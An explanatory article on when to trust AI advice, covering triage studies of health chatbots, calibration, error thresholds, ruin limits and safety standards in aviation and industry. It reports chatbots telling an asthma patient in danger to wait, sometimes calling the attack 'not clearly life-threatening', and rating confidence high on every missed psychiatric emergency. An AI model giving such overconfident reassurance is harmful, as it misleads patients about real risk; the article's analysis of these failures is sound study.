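# When to Trust AI Advice: Risk Thresholds and the Probability of Catastrophic Error

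## What does it mean for AI advice to be riskier than it is presented?

An AI adviser is an AI system whose conclusion or recommendation someone may act on, such as a chatbot that answers a question about a rash or a model that checks an engineer's calculations for a bridge. Wrong advice usually does little harm, but occasionally it leads to a death, and the person reading it may have only the way the answer reads to judge it by. Decision theory and the statistics of rare failures offer better guides, and researchers have begun to measure directly how language models (the programs that generate a chatbot's text) go wrong.

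A well-documented case comes from medicine. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that began two days later. The researchers wrote 60 short patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by adding a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious. For each version, they asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

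One of their patients is a 36-year-old with asthma who is still wheezing after four uses of a rescue inhaler. Three physicians had assigned this patient to the emergency department based on clinical guidelines. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 replies. One reply described the attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now".

That reply mixes four quantities: the chance that the advice is wrong, the chance that the patient follows it, the loss if it is wrong and the patient follows it, and the risk that the wording conveys.

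The system missed 28 out of 32 emergencies of this kind, but that is not the chance that its advice is wrong. For a patient who has just read "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", that chance is the share of people given the same answer who are in an emergency, which can be much lower. Suppose 1,000 people consult an adviser and 20 of them are in an emergency. The adviser misses half of the 20 and correctly tells the other 980 people that they can wait. Of the 990 people told they can wait, 10 are in danger, so about 1% of the adviser's reassurances are wrong even though it missed 50% of the emergencies.

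People also disagree about what counts as wrong advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, the system missed 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure rests on four descriptions of two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). They gave the same four descriptions to six other models, which missed 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the question was in a patient's own style and the answer in prose, and 21% when the same patient-style message required a single-letter answer. Every miss in prose was advice to see a doctor within a day or two, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if some reading came back high. The models did badly in every format on the asthma patient without measurements, but the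 physician who audited the answers did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible choice. An OpenAI spokesperson also objected that the company intends the tool for ongoing conversations, not for a single prompt and response, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*

A failure rate depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency, but the asthma replies are still a fair example of reassurance about a patient whom three physicians would have sent to hospital.

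People may well follow such a reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 participants judged medical answers from doctors and from a language model. They found even the model's low-accuracy answers trustworthy and reported a strong tendency to follow them. But in an experiment on moral advice in *Tailored to you* (2026), few participants adopted advice that came with a bad justification.

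The loss from wrong advice depends on whether the advice is too cautious or not cautious enough. ChatGPT Health also sent 64.8% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, which wastes an appointment, but telling someone in respiratory failure to wait can kill them. A catastrophic error is wrong advice that would cause severe or irreversible loss if someone followed it. Advice that the patient ignores still counts, because the adviser has failed just as badly.

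### Presented risk and actual risk

Advice states or implies some chance that following it will lead to a bad outcome, and this is its presented risk. Its actual risk is the chance of a bad outcome from following it, given all the available evidence, including evidence about the adviser.

The "actual" risk here is the best estimate a person could make from all the available evidence, rather than a hidden true number, so it changes with the evidence. If one in ten people who wait out a real emergency come to severe harm, somebody who knows only that the made-up adviser said to wait faces an actual risk of about 1% × 1/10, or one in a thousand. The actual risk is much higher for somebody who also knows that four doses of the inhaler have not stopped the wheezing, even though the advice is the same.

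The chance that people follow the advice plays no part in this calculation, since a person deciding whether to follow it wants to know what happens if they do. For the company that runs the adviser, or for a regulator, it comes back in:

P(harm from one answer) = P(wrong) × P(followed, given wrong) × P(severe loss, given wrong and followed)

If 60% of the people wrongly told to wait do wait, that is roughly 1% × 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 in 10,000.

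Advice is riskier than it is presented when its actual risk exceeds the risk it conveys. This comparison is imprecise for a phrase like "not clearly life-threatening", which one reader may take to mean "one in a hundred" and another "never". Limited evidence suggests that people tend towards trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that participants who read a model's standard explanations mostly overestimated how often its multiple-choice answers were right. Advice can also overstate risk. The Weather Channel has admitted to inflating small chances of rain, so it may report a 5% chance as 20%.

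When an adviser states a number, one can check it against results. An AI system's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its own answer is right, and calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. A weather forecaster who says "80% chance of rain" is calibrated at 80% if it rains on 80 of every 100 days when she says this, and overconfident if it rains on only 60. A single dry day doesn't show whether she is calibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make her useful. In a town where it rains four days in five, a forecaster who says 80% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

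An AI adviser's stated confidence can fail to show which of its answers are dangerous. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots written descriptions of psychiatric cases and asked for an urgency level and a confidence rating. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 of these answers and in 95.6% of all ratings, so a reader could not have used the confidence rating to pick out the dangerous answers.

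### Why a high average accuracy is little comfort

Suppose advisers A and B each answer 10,000 health questions, 100 of which describe emergencies, and each gets 99% right. Adviser A's 100 errors all concern trivia, such as the year a vitamin was discovered, while adviser B's are all on the emergency questions. If a trivial error does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 10,000, A's errors do 100 units of harm and B's do 1 million. Accuracy depends only on the number of errors. Expected loss is the sum of each possible error's probability multiplied by its harm, so a few errors can account for nearly all of it.

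Real systems show milder versions of this. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health assigned the right urgency to 93.0% of semi-urgent cases and 48.4% of emergencies (on the four disputed descriptions). More recent systems do better, but the pattern remains. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 of 150 answers to respiratory questions (4.7%), including 4 of the 50 high-risk cases (8.0%).

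The psychiatric study found nearly the opposite. Overall accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8% across the 15 chatbots, but in 763 of the 786 errors, the chatbot recommended more urgent care than the case called for. A chatbot's overall score was therefore a poor guide to how many emergencies it missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.0 percentage points higher overall than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but missed one more emergency out of 28. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.4 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4 but caught two more. Differences of one or two cases are far too small to rank the models on emergencies, but Gemini's 25-point gain in overall accuracy brought no visible improvement in catching them.

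### Exposure

A tiny chance of failure adds up over many uses. Exposure, n, is the number of times an adviser gives advice and someone acts on it. If each use has a probability p of ending in failure, the expected number of failures is np.

To get the chance of at least one failure, start from the chance of none. One use goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about another, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Hence:

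P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = one in a million and n = one million, np is exactly 1, and the formula gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure. The expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to explain why rare harmful outputs matter, and approximates 1 − (1 − p)^n by np. This approximation works when np is well below one, but at np = 1 it gives 100% instead of 63%.

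| Uses, with p = one in a million | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 11,000 (once a day for 30 years) | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 4,000,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 40,000,000 | 40 | practically 100% |

The bottom row is plausible. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT every day. Many of them won't act on the answer, but if one in ten did, the row for 4,000,000 would describe a single day. The one-in-a-million p is an assumption, not a measurement. A person who asks one question a day can reasonably ignore a chance of failure that the company can't. The company may also have trouble detecting such failures, because tests may cover thousands of queries while a deployed model processes billions a day, as Anthropic's *Forecasting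 rare language model behaviors* notes.

All the percentages in the last column assume that failures are independent, but failures in AI advice often aren't. Suppose a million people with asthma ask the same model the same question during a week of wildfire smoke. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the model has the answer wrong, and if it does, it gives everyone the wrong answer. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 63% to one in a million because all million failures would occur together.

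Most situations lie somewhere between that and full independence. Suppose nobody knows how often the model fails on the smoke question, and the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure over a million uses is now half of 86%, or 43%. Uncertainty about a shared failure rate can lower the chance of seeing any failure but never raise it, and it makes the bad cases worse. For a hospital whose staff all consult one model, this clustering of failures may well be the greater worry.

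Failures cluster by question. ChatGPT Health gave too little urgency to the asthma case in 28 of 32 replies and to the ketoacidosis case in 5 of 32. It made the same error in none of 128 replies to a supplementary set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). If those 33 errors had fallen at random across the six conditions, each condition would have had about five or six. The useful quantity is therefore often a question's failure probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that question shows the failure.

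Asking the same question again may not help much. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent identical messages three times to chatbots on a low randomness setting, the answers had an agreement score of 0.971, where 1 is perfect. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can shift the probability of a harmful output by several factors of ten, so a safe answer to one person's wording is weak evidence that the next person's will also get a safe answer.

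Presented risk can be too low for reasons that counting uses will not reveal. One reason is overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. Another is argument failure, which occurs when the theory, model or calculation behind a stated probability is unsound. The probability may then be far off even though the adviser reports it faithfully. Finally, an adviser that compares many options and recommends the one that looks safest is more likely to choose one whose risk it has underestimated.

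## How sure must one be before acting on AI advice?

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks an AI adviser whether she can take a new painkiller with it, and the answer is yes. Her doctor can see her tomorrow. If she follows the advice now, she gains a day of relief if it is right but may bleed internally if it is wrong. Even if she knew the exact chance that the advice was wrong, whether that chance was low enough to act on would depend on how much she stood to gain and lose.

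Call the chance of error p. The default is what she would do without the advice, which here is to wait for the doctor. Right advice gains her B compared with the default, and wrong advice loses her L. The expected value of acting on the advice is therefore:

(1 − p)B − pL

Waiting has a value of zero, because B and L are both differences from waiting. She should act when the expression above is positive, which happens when:

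p < B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the error threshold, the highest probability of error at which acting is still worthwhile. The threshold is 50% if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 1/1001, or about 0.1%, if the loss is a thousand times the gain. When the loss is much larger than the gain, making the loss ten times larger divides the threshold by about ten.

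Suppose she considers a serious bleed about as bad as 10,000 days of pain, and one in ten people who wrongly combine the two drugs has such a bleed. Measured in days of relief, B is 1 and L is 10,000 × 1/10, or 1,000, so her error threshold is about 0.1%.

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, not the chance of a bleed. The chance of a bleed already includes the one in ten, so if she used it with an L of 1,000, she would count the one in ten twice and accept about ten times too much risk. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn of the same double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent.

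### Reading machines and tuberculosis

Engineers and doctors worked out this rule long before chatbots existed. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, some of them smudged. He asked which decisions would minimise the expected loss if the machine could reject a character instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

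The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) sets out Chow's rule with three costs: C_c for a correct answer, C_r for a rejection and C_e for an error, in increasing order. Rejecting a character costs C_r for certain. Reading it costs (1 − p)C_c + pC_e on average. Reading is cheaper when:

p < (C_r − C_c)/(C_e − C_c)

This is the same threshold as before. The gain from reading a character correctly instead of rejecting it is B = C_r − C_c, the extra loss from misreading it is L = C_e − C_r, and B + L = C_e − C_c. If a correct reading costs nothing and having a clerk check a rejected character costs a fiftieth as much as an error, the machine should read every character that it has less than a 2% chance of misreading.

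In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the idea into medicine by asking how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. As Djulbegovic and colleagues state the rule, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Treatment is an error if the patient is healthy, so if p is the probability of error, the probability of disease is 1 − p. Writing L for H and rearranging gives p < B/(B + L) again.

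The threshold for acting can be low. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed attempts to calculate it for tuberculosis of the lungs, which often kills people who go untreated. Most of the calculated thresholds were a 2–3% probability of disease. A doctor who followed them would be right to treat some patients who had a 97% chance of not having tuberculosis. Requiring advice to be "at least 95% reliable" before anyone acts on it makes no sense without considering the losses from acting on wrong advice and from ignoring correct advice.

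Doctors don't behave this way, though. Most in the studies said they would not treat a patient whose probability of tuberculosis was below 20–50%. One explanation is that they regret causing a death more than allowing one. In a Rwandan study with 28 participants, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the participants' intuitive threshold was 52.5%, so regret explains only part of the gap. The doctors' estimates of the individual harms gave about the same threshold as figures from the medical literature. De Rooij and colleagues take this to mean that people have trouble combining the harms into a single threshold. That is a reason to calculate the threshold explicitly, although the doctors' intuition may reflect something the formula leaves out, such as the strain on a clinic that treats 30 healthy people for each sick one.

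Doctors rightly require less certainty before treating a patient who is in more danger. When researchers showed South African clinicians made-up cases of HIV patients with possible tuberculosis, the clinicians' choices implied a treatment threshold of about an 80% probability of tuberculosis for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one.

### Checking before acting

The woman with the painkiller could also ring a pharmacist. Suppose this costs her c, in time and trouble, and that the pharmacist catches a share d of the adviser's errors. If the pharmacist finds an error, she waits for the doctor and has lost only c. If not, she takes the painkiller. The expected value of checking first is:

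(1 − p)B − p(1 − d)L − c

Compared with acting unchecked, the call saves pdL on average and costs c. It is therefore the better choice when:

p > c/(dL)

Compared with declining the advice and waiting, checking is better when the expression for its value is positive, which means:

p < (B − c)/(B + (1 − d)L)

Suppose calling the pharmacist is as bad as losing a tenth of a day's relief, and the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten. Then B = 1, L = 1,000, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9. The lower limit is 0.1/900, or about 0.011%, and the upper limit is 0.9/101, or about 0.9%. She should act without checking if the probability of a catastrophic error is below the lower limit, call the pharmacist if it is between the two, and wait for the doctor if it is above the upper limit.

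| Chance of error | Value of acting unchecked | Value of checking first | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −4.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2% | −19 | −1.1 | 0 |

Without the pharmacist, she should act on advice only if its chance of error is below 0.1%. Because she can ask the pharmacist, she can use advice with a 0.5% chance of error after checking it, but she should no longer act on advice with a 0.05% chance of error without checking it.

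A check can also be too much trouble to be worth making at any p. The two limits meet when c = dBL/(B + L), which is about 0.9 here. If the call took most of the day she hoped to gain, she should go back to the single threshold.

Pauker and Kassirer derived this kind of three-way rule for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They advise withholding treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treating without a test when it is above a higher one, and testing in between.

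The numbers above assume that the check raises no false alarms, but a cautious pharmacist will sometimes reject good advice. If she rejects a share f of it, checking is better than acting unchecked when p > (c + fB)/(dL + fB), and better than declining when p < ((1 − f)B − c)/((1 − f)B + (1 − d)L). With f = 0.1, the range of p in which checking is best shrinks to between 0.022% and 0.79%. When c is zero, these are the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for medical tests, rewritten in terms of the chance of error.

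The share of errors caught matters more. If the pharmacist caught only half of them, the upper limit would fall from 0.9% to 0.18%, so the share that real checks catch should be measured rather than guessed. The checker can also choose how strict to be. A stricter checker catches more errors, which raises d, but also rejects more good advice, which raises f. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that doctors who ignore this choice and treat a graded test result as simply positive or negative end up testing too little.

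### When some errors are much worse than others

So far all wrong advice has had the same expected loss, but the rule extends easily to errors of different severity. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state it in a general form in which each kind of error can have its own loss: abstain when the expected loss of the best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. For advice with several grades of error, where grade i has probability p_i and loss L_i, this means acting when:

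(1 − Σp_i)B > Σp_iL_i

The sum on the right can depend almost entirely on its rarest term. Suppose right advice is worth 1 and wrong advice comes in three grades:

| Grade of error | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Serious | 0.1% | 100 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophic | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1.00 |

The advice is right about 95% of the time, so the expected gain is about 0.95. Minor and serious errors together add 0.15 to the expected loss, and if they were the only errors, acting would be an easy choice. Catastrophic errors happen only once in 100,000 answers, but they raise the expected loss to 1.15 and account for 87% of it. The expected loss is then larger than the expected gain, so the right choice is not to act on the advice.

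A rarer grade adds more to the sum than the one before it whenever its severity rises by a larger factor than its probability falls. Here the loss increases a thousandfold from serious to catastrophic, while the probability falls a hundredfold. If this pattern continued through ever worse grades, the sum would grow without limit and no action would ever pass the rule. This is one reason some people prefer fixed limits on ruinous risk.

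Even with three grades of error, the decision depends on the rate that is hardest to measure, that of catastrophic error. If the catastrophic error happened 7 times in a million answers instead of 10, the expected loss would be 0.85 and she should act. No ordinary test of an AI adviser could distinguish those two rates. When the rarest grade accounts for most of the expected loss, the formula is more useful for identifying what one needs to find out than for deciding whether to act.

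Some organisations also can't weigh the cost of declining advice against the losses from accepting it, for example because the cost is in money and the losses are in lives. Franc and colleagues describe an alternative, in which a hospital could set a maximum average loss for the advice it accepts and then accept as much as it can within this limit. They prove that the best strategy again accepts an answer when its expected loss is below some cutoff, but this cutoff can be looser than the hospital's target. Suppose the target is an average error rate of 1%, and the adviser has a 0.5% chance of error on 90 questions and a 5% chance on another 10. The average over all 100 is 0.95%, so the hospital would accept every answer, including ten that each have five times the target error rate. This is harmless when errors are mild, but when they are catastrophic, a limit on the average lets the hospital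 accept reckless answers because the others are safe.

### Which error rate, and compared with what?

The p in all these formulas is the chance of error for the question at hand, but users usually know at most an average. Consider an adviser that is wrong 99% of the time on one question in a hundred and 0.01% of the time on the rest, for an average error rate of about 1%. Someone with the same stakes as the blood-thinner patient should ignore this adviser if they can't tell the two kinds of question apart, since 1% is too high even when they can ask a pharmacist. If they can tell them apart, they should act on the answers to the other 99% of questions without checking them.

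*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem, in which an AI system has correct answers at scattered points and has to fill in the gaps. Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge, which alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones, so the average weighted by time spent on each span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Someone who trusts spans up to 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the first average and refuse it based on the second. Testing the system on a fair sample of users' own questions would avoid this bias. The more general point is that a system can be worth using only for people who can tell where it is reliable.

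An error in p directly affects the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when its input probabilities are wrong. A user who believes that p is 0.01% when it is 1% will follow the rule correctly and still lose about 9 units on average each time.

The other half of the comparison is the default. Waiting for a doctor sounds safe, but doctors make mistakes as well, and waiting can do harm by itself. If the alternative to an AI adviser is a human one, the sensible comparison is between their expected losses:

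Σp_iL_i for the AI adviser against Σq_iL_i for the human

where q_i is the human's chance of making an error of grade i, and the cost and delay of consulting each of them go on top. Suppose a doctor gives wrong advice 5% of the time with an average loss of 10, and an AI adviser gives wrong advice 1% of the time with an average loss of 100. The doctor's expected loss is 0.5 and the AI adviser's is 1, even though the AI adviser is wrong a fifth as often. With the average losses the other way round, the AI adviser would be better by a factor of 50.

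Ignoring AI advice whenever one is in doubt can also cause errors. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations and told them that an evaluator would help decide who got more work. The freelancers changed their answers to match the AI in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see how often they did so, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they wanted to avoid looking dependent on a machine. Putting an image in the wrong category hurts nobody, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when an error could kill.

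### Should the adviser give a verdict or a probability?

When an AI adviser answers with an unqualified "yes", somebody has decided that the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore. Philosophers of science have argued about such decisions since the 1950s. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Richard Rudner started the modern debate in 1953 with *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. It takes more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists therefore have to make value judgments as part of doing science, and can't leave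 them all to politicians and customers.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but not to children, so no single level of evidence is right for accepting that hypothesis.

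Rudner had already considered this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 90% confident in something is different from accepting a statement about one's confidence. A forecaster can be 90% sure of rain without accepting any such statement. I think this answer succeeds against Rudner's version of the objection.

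A better answer to Jeffrey is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives an example. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a risk, and those decisions could make dioxin look safer or more dangerous. A probability from an AI adviser depends on similar choices, such as what its developers counted as a wrong answer in testing. Jeffrey's division of labour can still be a good policy, but the person who receives the probability should know about these choices, because they can change it by more than the error threshold allows.

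The practical case for Jeffrey's side is strong for AI advisers, because one system answers millions of people with different stakes. Suppose its answer that a painkiller is safe has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. A healthy person who would lose ten times what she stands to gain has an error threshold of about 9%, so she should take the painkiller. The woman on a blood thinner has a threshold of 0.1%, so she shouldn't, at least without checking. Reporting the 0.5% chance of error would let both choose correctly, whereas a verdict of "safe" would endanger the woman on the blood thinner.

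A confidence estimate has to be precise enough for the decision it informs. In *The Scientist Qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele argued that experts who translate their beliefs into a standard scale of words have to make value judgements about which way to round. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used such a scale, with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the last of which covered everything from 90% to 100%. That is adequate for research on multiple-choice questions, but someone whose error threshold is 0.1% can't tell from "almost certain" whether the risk of error is low enough to act.

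As a compromise, the user can state her threshold and have the AI adviser apply it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposed telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns nothing. With B = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the error threshold B/(B + L) is 1 − t, so the instruction matches the scoring. A user who can tolerate a 10% chance of error would set t = 90%.

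Language models have mostly been bad at following such instructions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models answered nearly every question even when the penalty was high. The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. On very hard exam questions with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models, but they all still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Their stated confidence was far too high, so even the correct rule let through too many errors.

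Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that a model can abstain often without following the threshold it was given. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but reduced it by less than one percentage point. The models barely used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct.

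Larger models seem to do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

Training can help too. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow whatever confidence target the user set, which an earlier attempt had failed to do. They traced the failure to a step in the training method. The method sampled a group of answers to each question, scored them and divided the scores by their spread. If a group contained right and wrong answers but no abstentions, this division cancelled out the size of the penalty, so the model got the same signal whether an error lost 1 point or 9. They removed the division and made some adjustments to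 keep the training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

That is real progress, but a user who asked for 90% and got 81% would accept nearly twice as many errors as she intended. Catastrophic stakes are also far outside the range of these experiments. None of them set a target above about 99% confidence, and the woman on the blood thinner needs 99.9%.

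For now, when much is at stake, it is safer for the adviser to report a probability and for a person or a separate program to apply the threshold. This doesn't correct an inaccurate probability. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at 75% than offering the models the words "I abstain". Sometimes a verdict is better than a probability. If someone describes the symptoms of a stroke, the adviser should just tell her to call an ambulance, because nearly everybody's stakes favor the same action and time spent thinking about probabilities could do her serious harm.

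### Does knowledge depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers think the stakes affect even what a person knows. Jason Stanley defended this view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) with a well-known example. Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, it seems natural to say she knows the bank will be open this Saturday. But if she will default on a large payment unless she gets there in time, it seems natural to say she doesn't know and ought to check, although her evidence is the same. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had argued for a similar view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). They start from the principle that someone who knows something can reasonably act on it. On this principle, if Hannah can't reasonably act as though the bank will be open, she doesn't know it will be.

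Critics find it odd that someone could lose knowledge because a friend offered her a bet. Contextualists such as Keith DeRose hold instead that the word "know" sets a higher standard when speakers are discussing something important, so the change is in the language rather than in Hannah. The intuition that stakes affect knowledge may also be weaker than philosophers assumed. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and colleagues reported surveys in many countries in which raising the stakes made little or no difference to whether people said a character knew something.

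A 0.5% chance of error is too high for the woman with the painkiller to act on without checking, whether or not she counts as knowing that the drugs are safe together. The debate is still a reason for her to be wary of the word "know". An adviser that tells her "we know this combination is safe" may be relying on a standard that someone with much less to lose would find good enough.

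## What limit applies when a single error would be ruinous?

The rule of acting only when the chance of error is below B/(B + L) compares average gains with average losses. It works well for someone who makes many similar decisions and can absorb an occasional loss. But some losses leave no chance to recover through later decisions, as when a single trade bankrupts a trading firm.

Suppose a firm stakes everything it owns each time it follows an AI adviser's recommendation, with a 99.9% chance of growing by 1% and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Each decision raises its expected wealth by about 0.9%, but the chance of surviving n decisions is 0.999^n, which is only 37% for 1,000 decisions. A firm that survives all 1,000 is about 21,000 times as rich as when it started. The average outcome is therefore about 7,700 times the starting wealth, even though the firm loses everything in 63%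 of cases. After 10,000 decisions the average is higher still, but the firm has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving.

Defenders of averaging reply that the firm has left something out of L, because ruin also costs it every gain it would have made later. Let W be what the firm's future is worth. Going ahead leaves the firm with B + W if the advice is right and nothing if it is wrong, while declining leaves it with W. It should go ahead when:

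(1 − p)(B + W) > W, which means p < B/(B + W)

This is the old threshold with W in place of L. If the future is worth 1,000 times the gain from one decision, the firm should accept at most about a 0.1% chance of ruin. Critics object that hardly anyone can estimate W, and that the threshold would still justify risking everything for a large enough gain. Someone who keeps taking such bets will almost certainly be ruined eventually. The critics prefer a fixed limit on the chance of ruin, however large the gain. Arithmetic can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about whether any gain could make up for ruin.

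The limit on the chance of ruin has to cover the whole series of decisions. Someone who will accept a total chance R over n decisions can accept about R/n in each, so a 1% limit over 1,000 decisions allows about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin per decision.

It also matters who would be ruined. If a thousand firms each take an independent 0.1% chance of bankruptcy, about one fails and the economy carries on. A government can reasonably average over those firms, even though no firm can average over its own bankruptcies. Nobody can average over an irreversible loss that hits a whole society at once. A shared adviser can turn the firms' independent risks into a risk of that kind of loss, because one mistake can bankrupt all thousand together.

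### Limits in dangerous industries

Regulators have set limits on the probability of disaster for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US aviation regulator, covers failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. For failures that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers, the limit is one in ten million per flight hour.

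The British officials who certified Concorde derived the one-in-a-billion limit in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That left one accident per ten million flight hours for all such faults together. Because adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour.

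The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion by itself. An aircraft maker also has to show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe, and it can't use the calculation to dismiss a failure that experience indicates can happen. An AI adviser is a single point of failure if its answers are carried out unchecked. The FAA's standard would then require an independent safeguard, however low the adviser's error rate appeared.

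The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for automatic safety systems, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. For systems that rarely have to act, the average chance of failure each time they are needed must be below 1 in 10 at level 1. This limit is ten times lower at each higher level, down to 1 in 10,000 at level 4, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024). Systems that act often or continuously have hourly limits instead, from 1 in 100,000 at level 1 to 1 in 100 million at level 4, according to Zamalloa-Chion's *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (2025), a survey of safety limits posted on the forum LessWrong.

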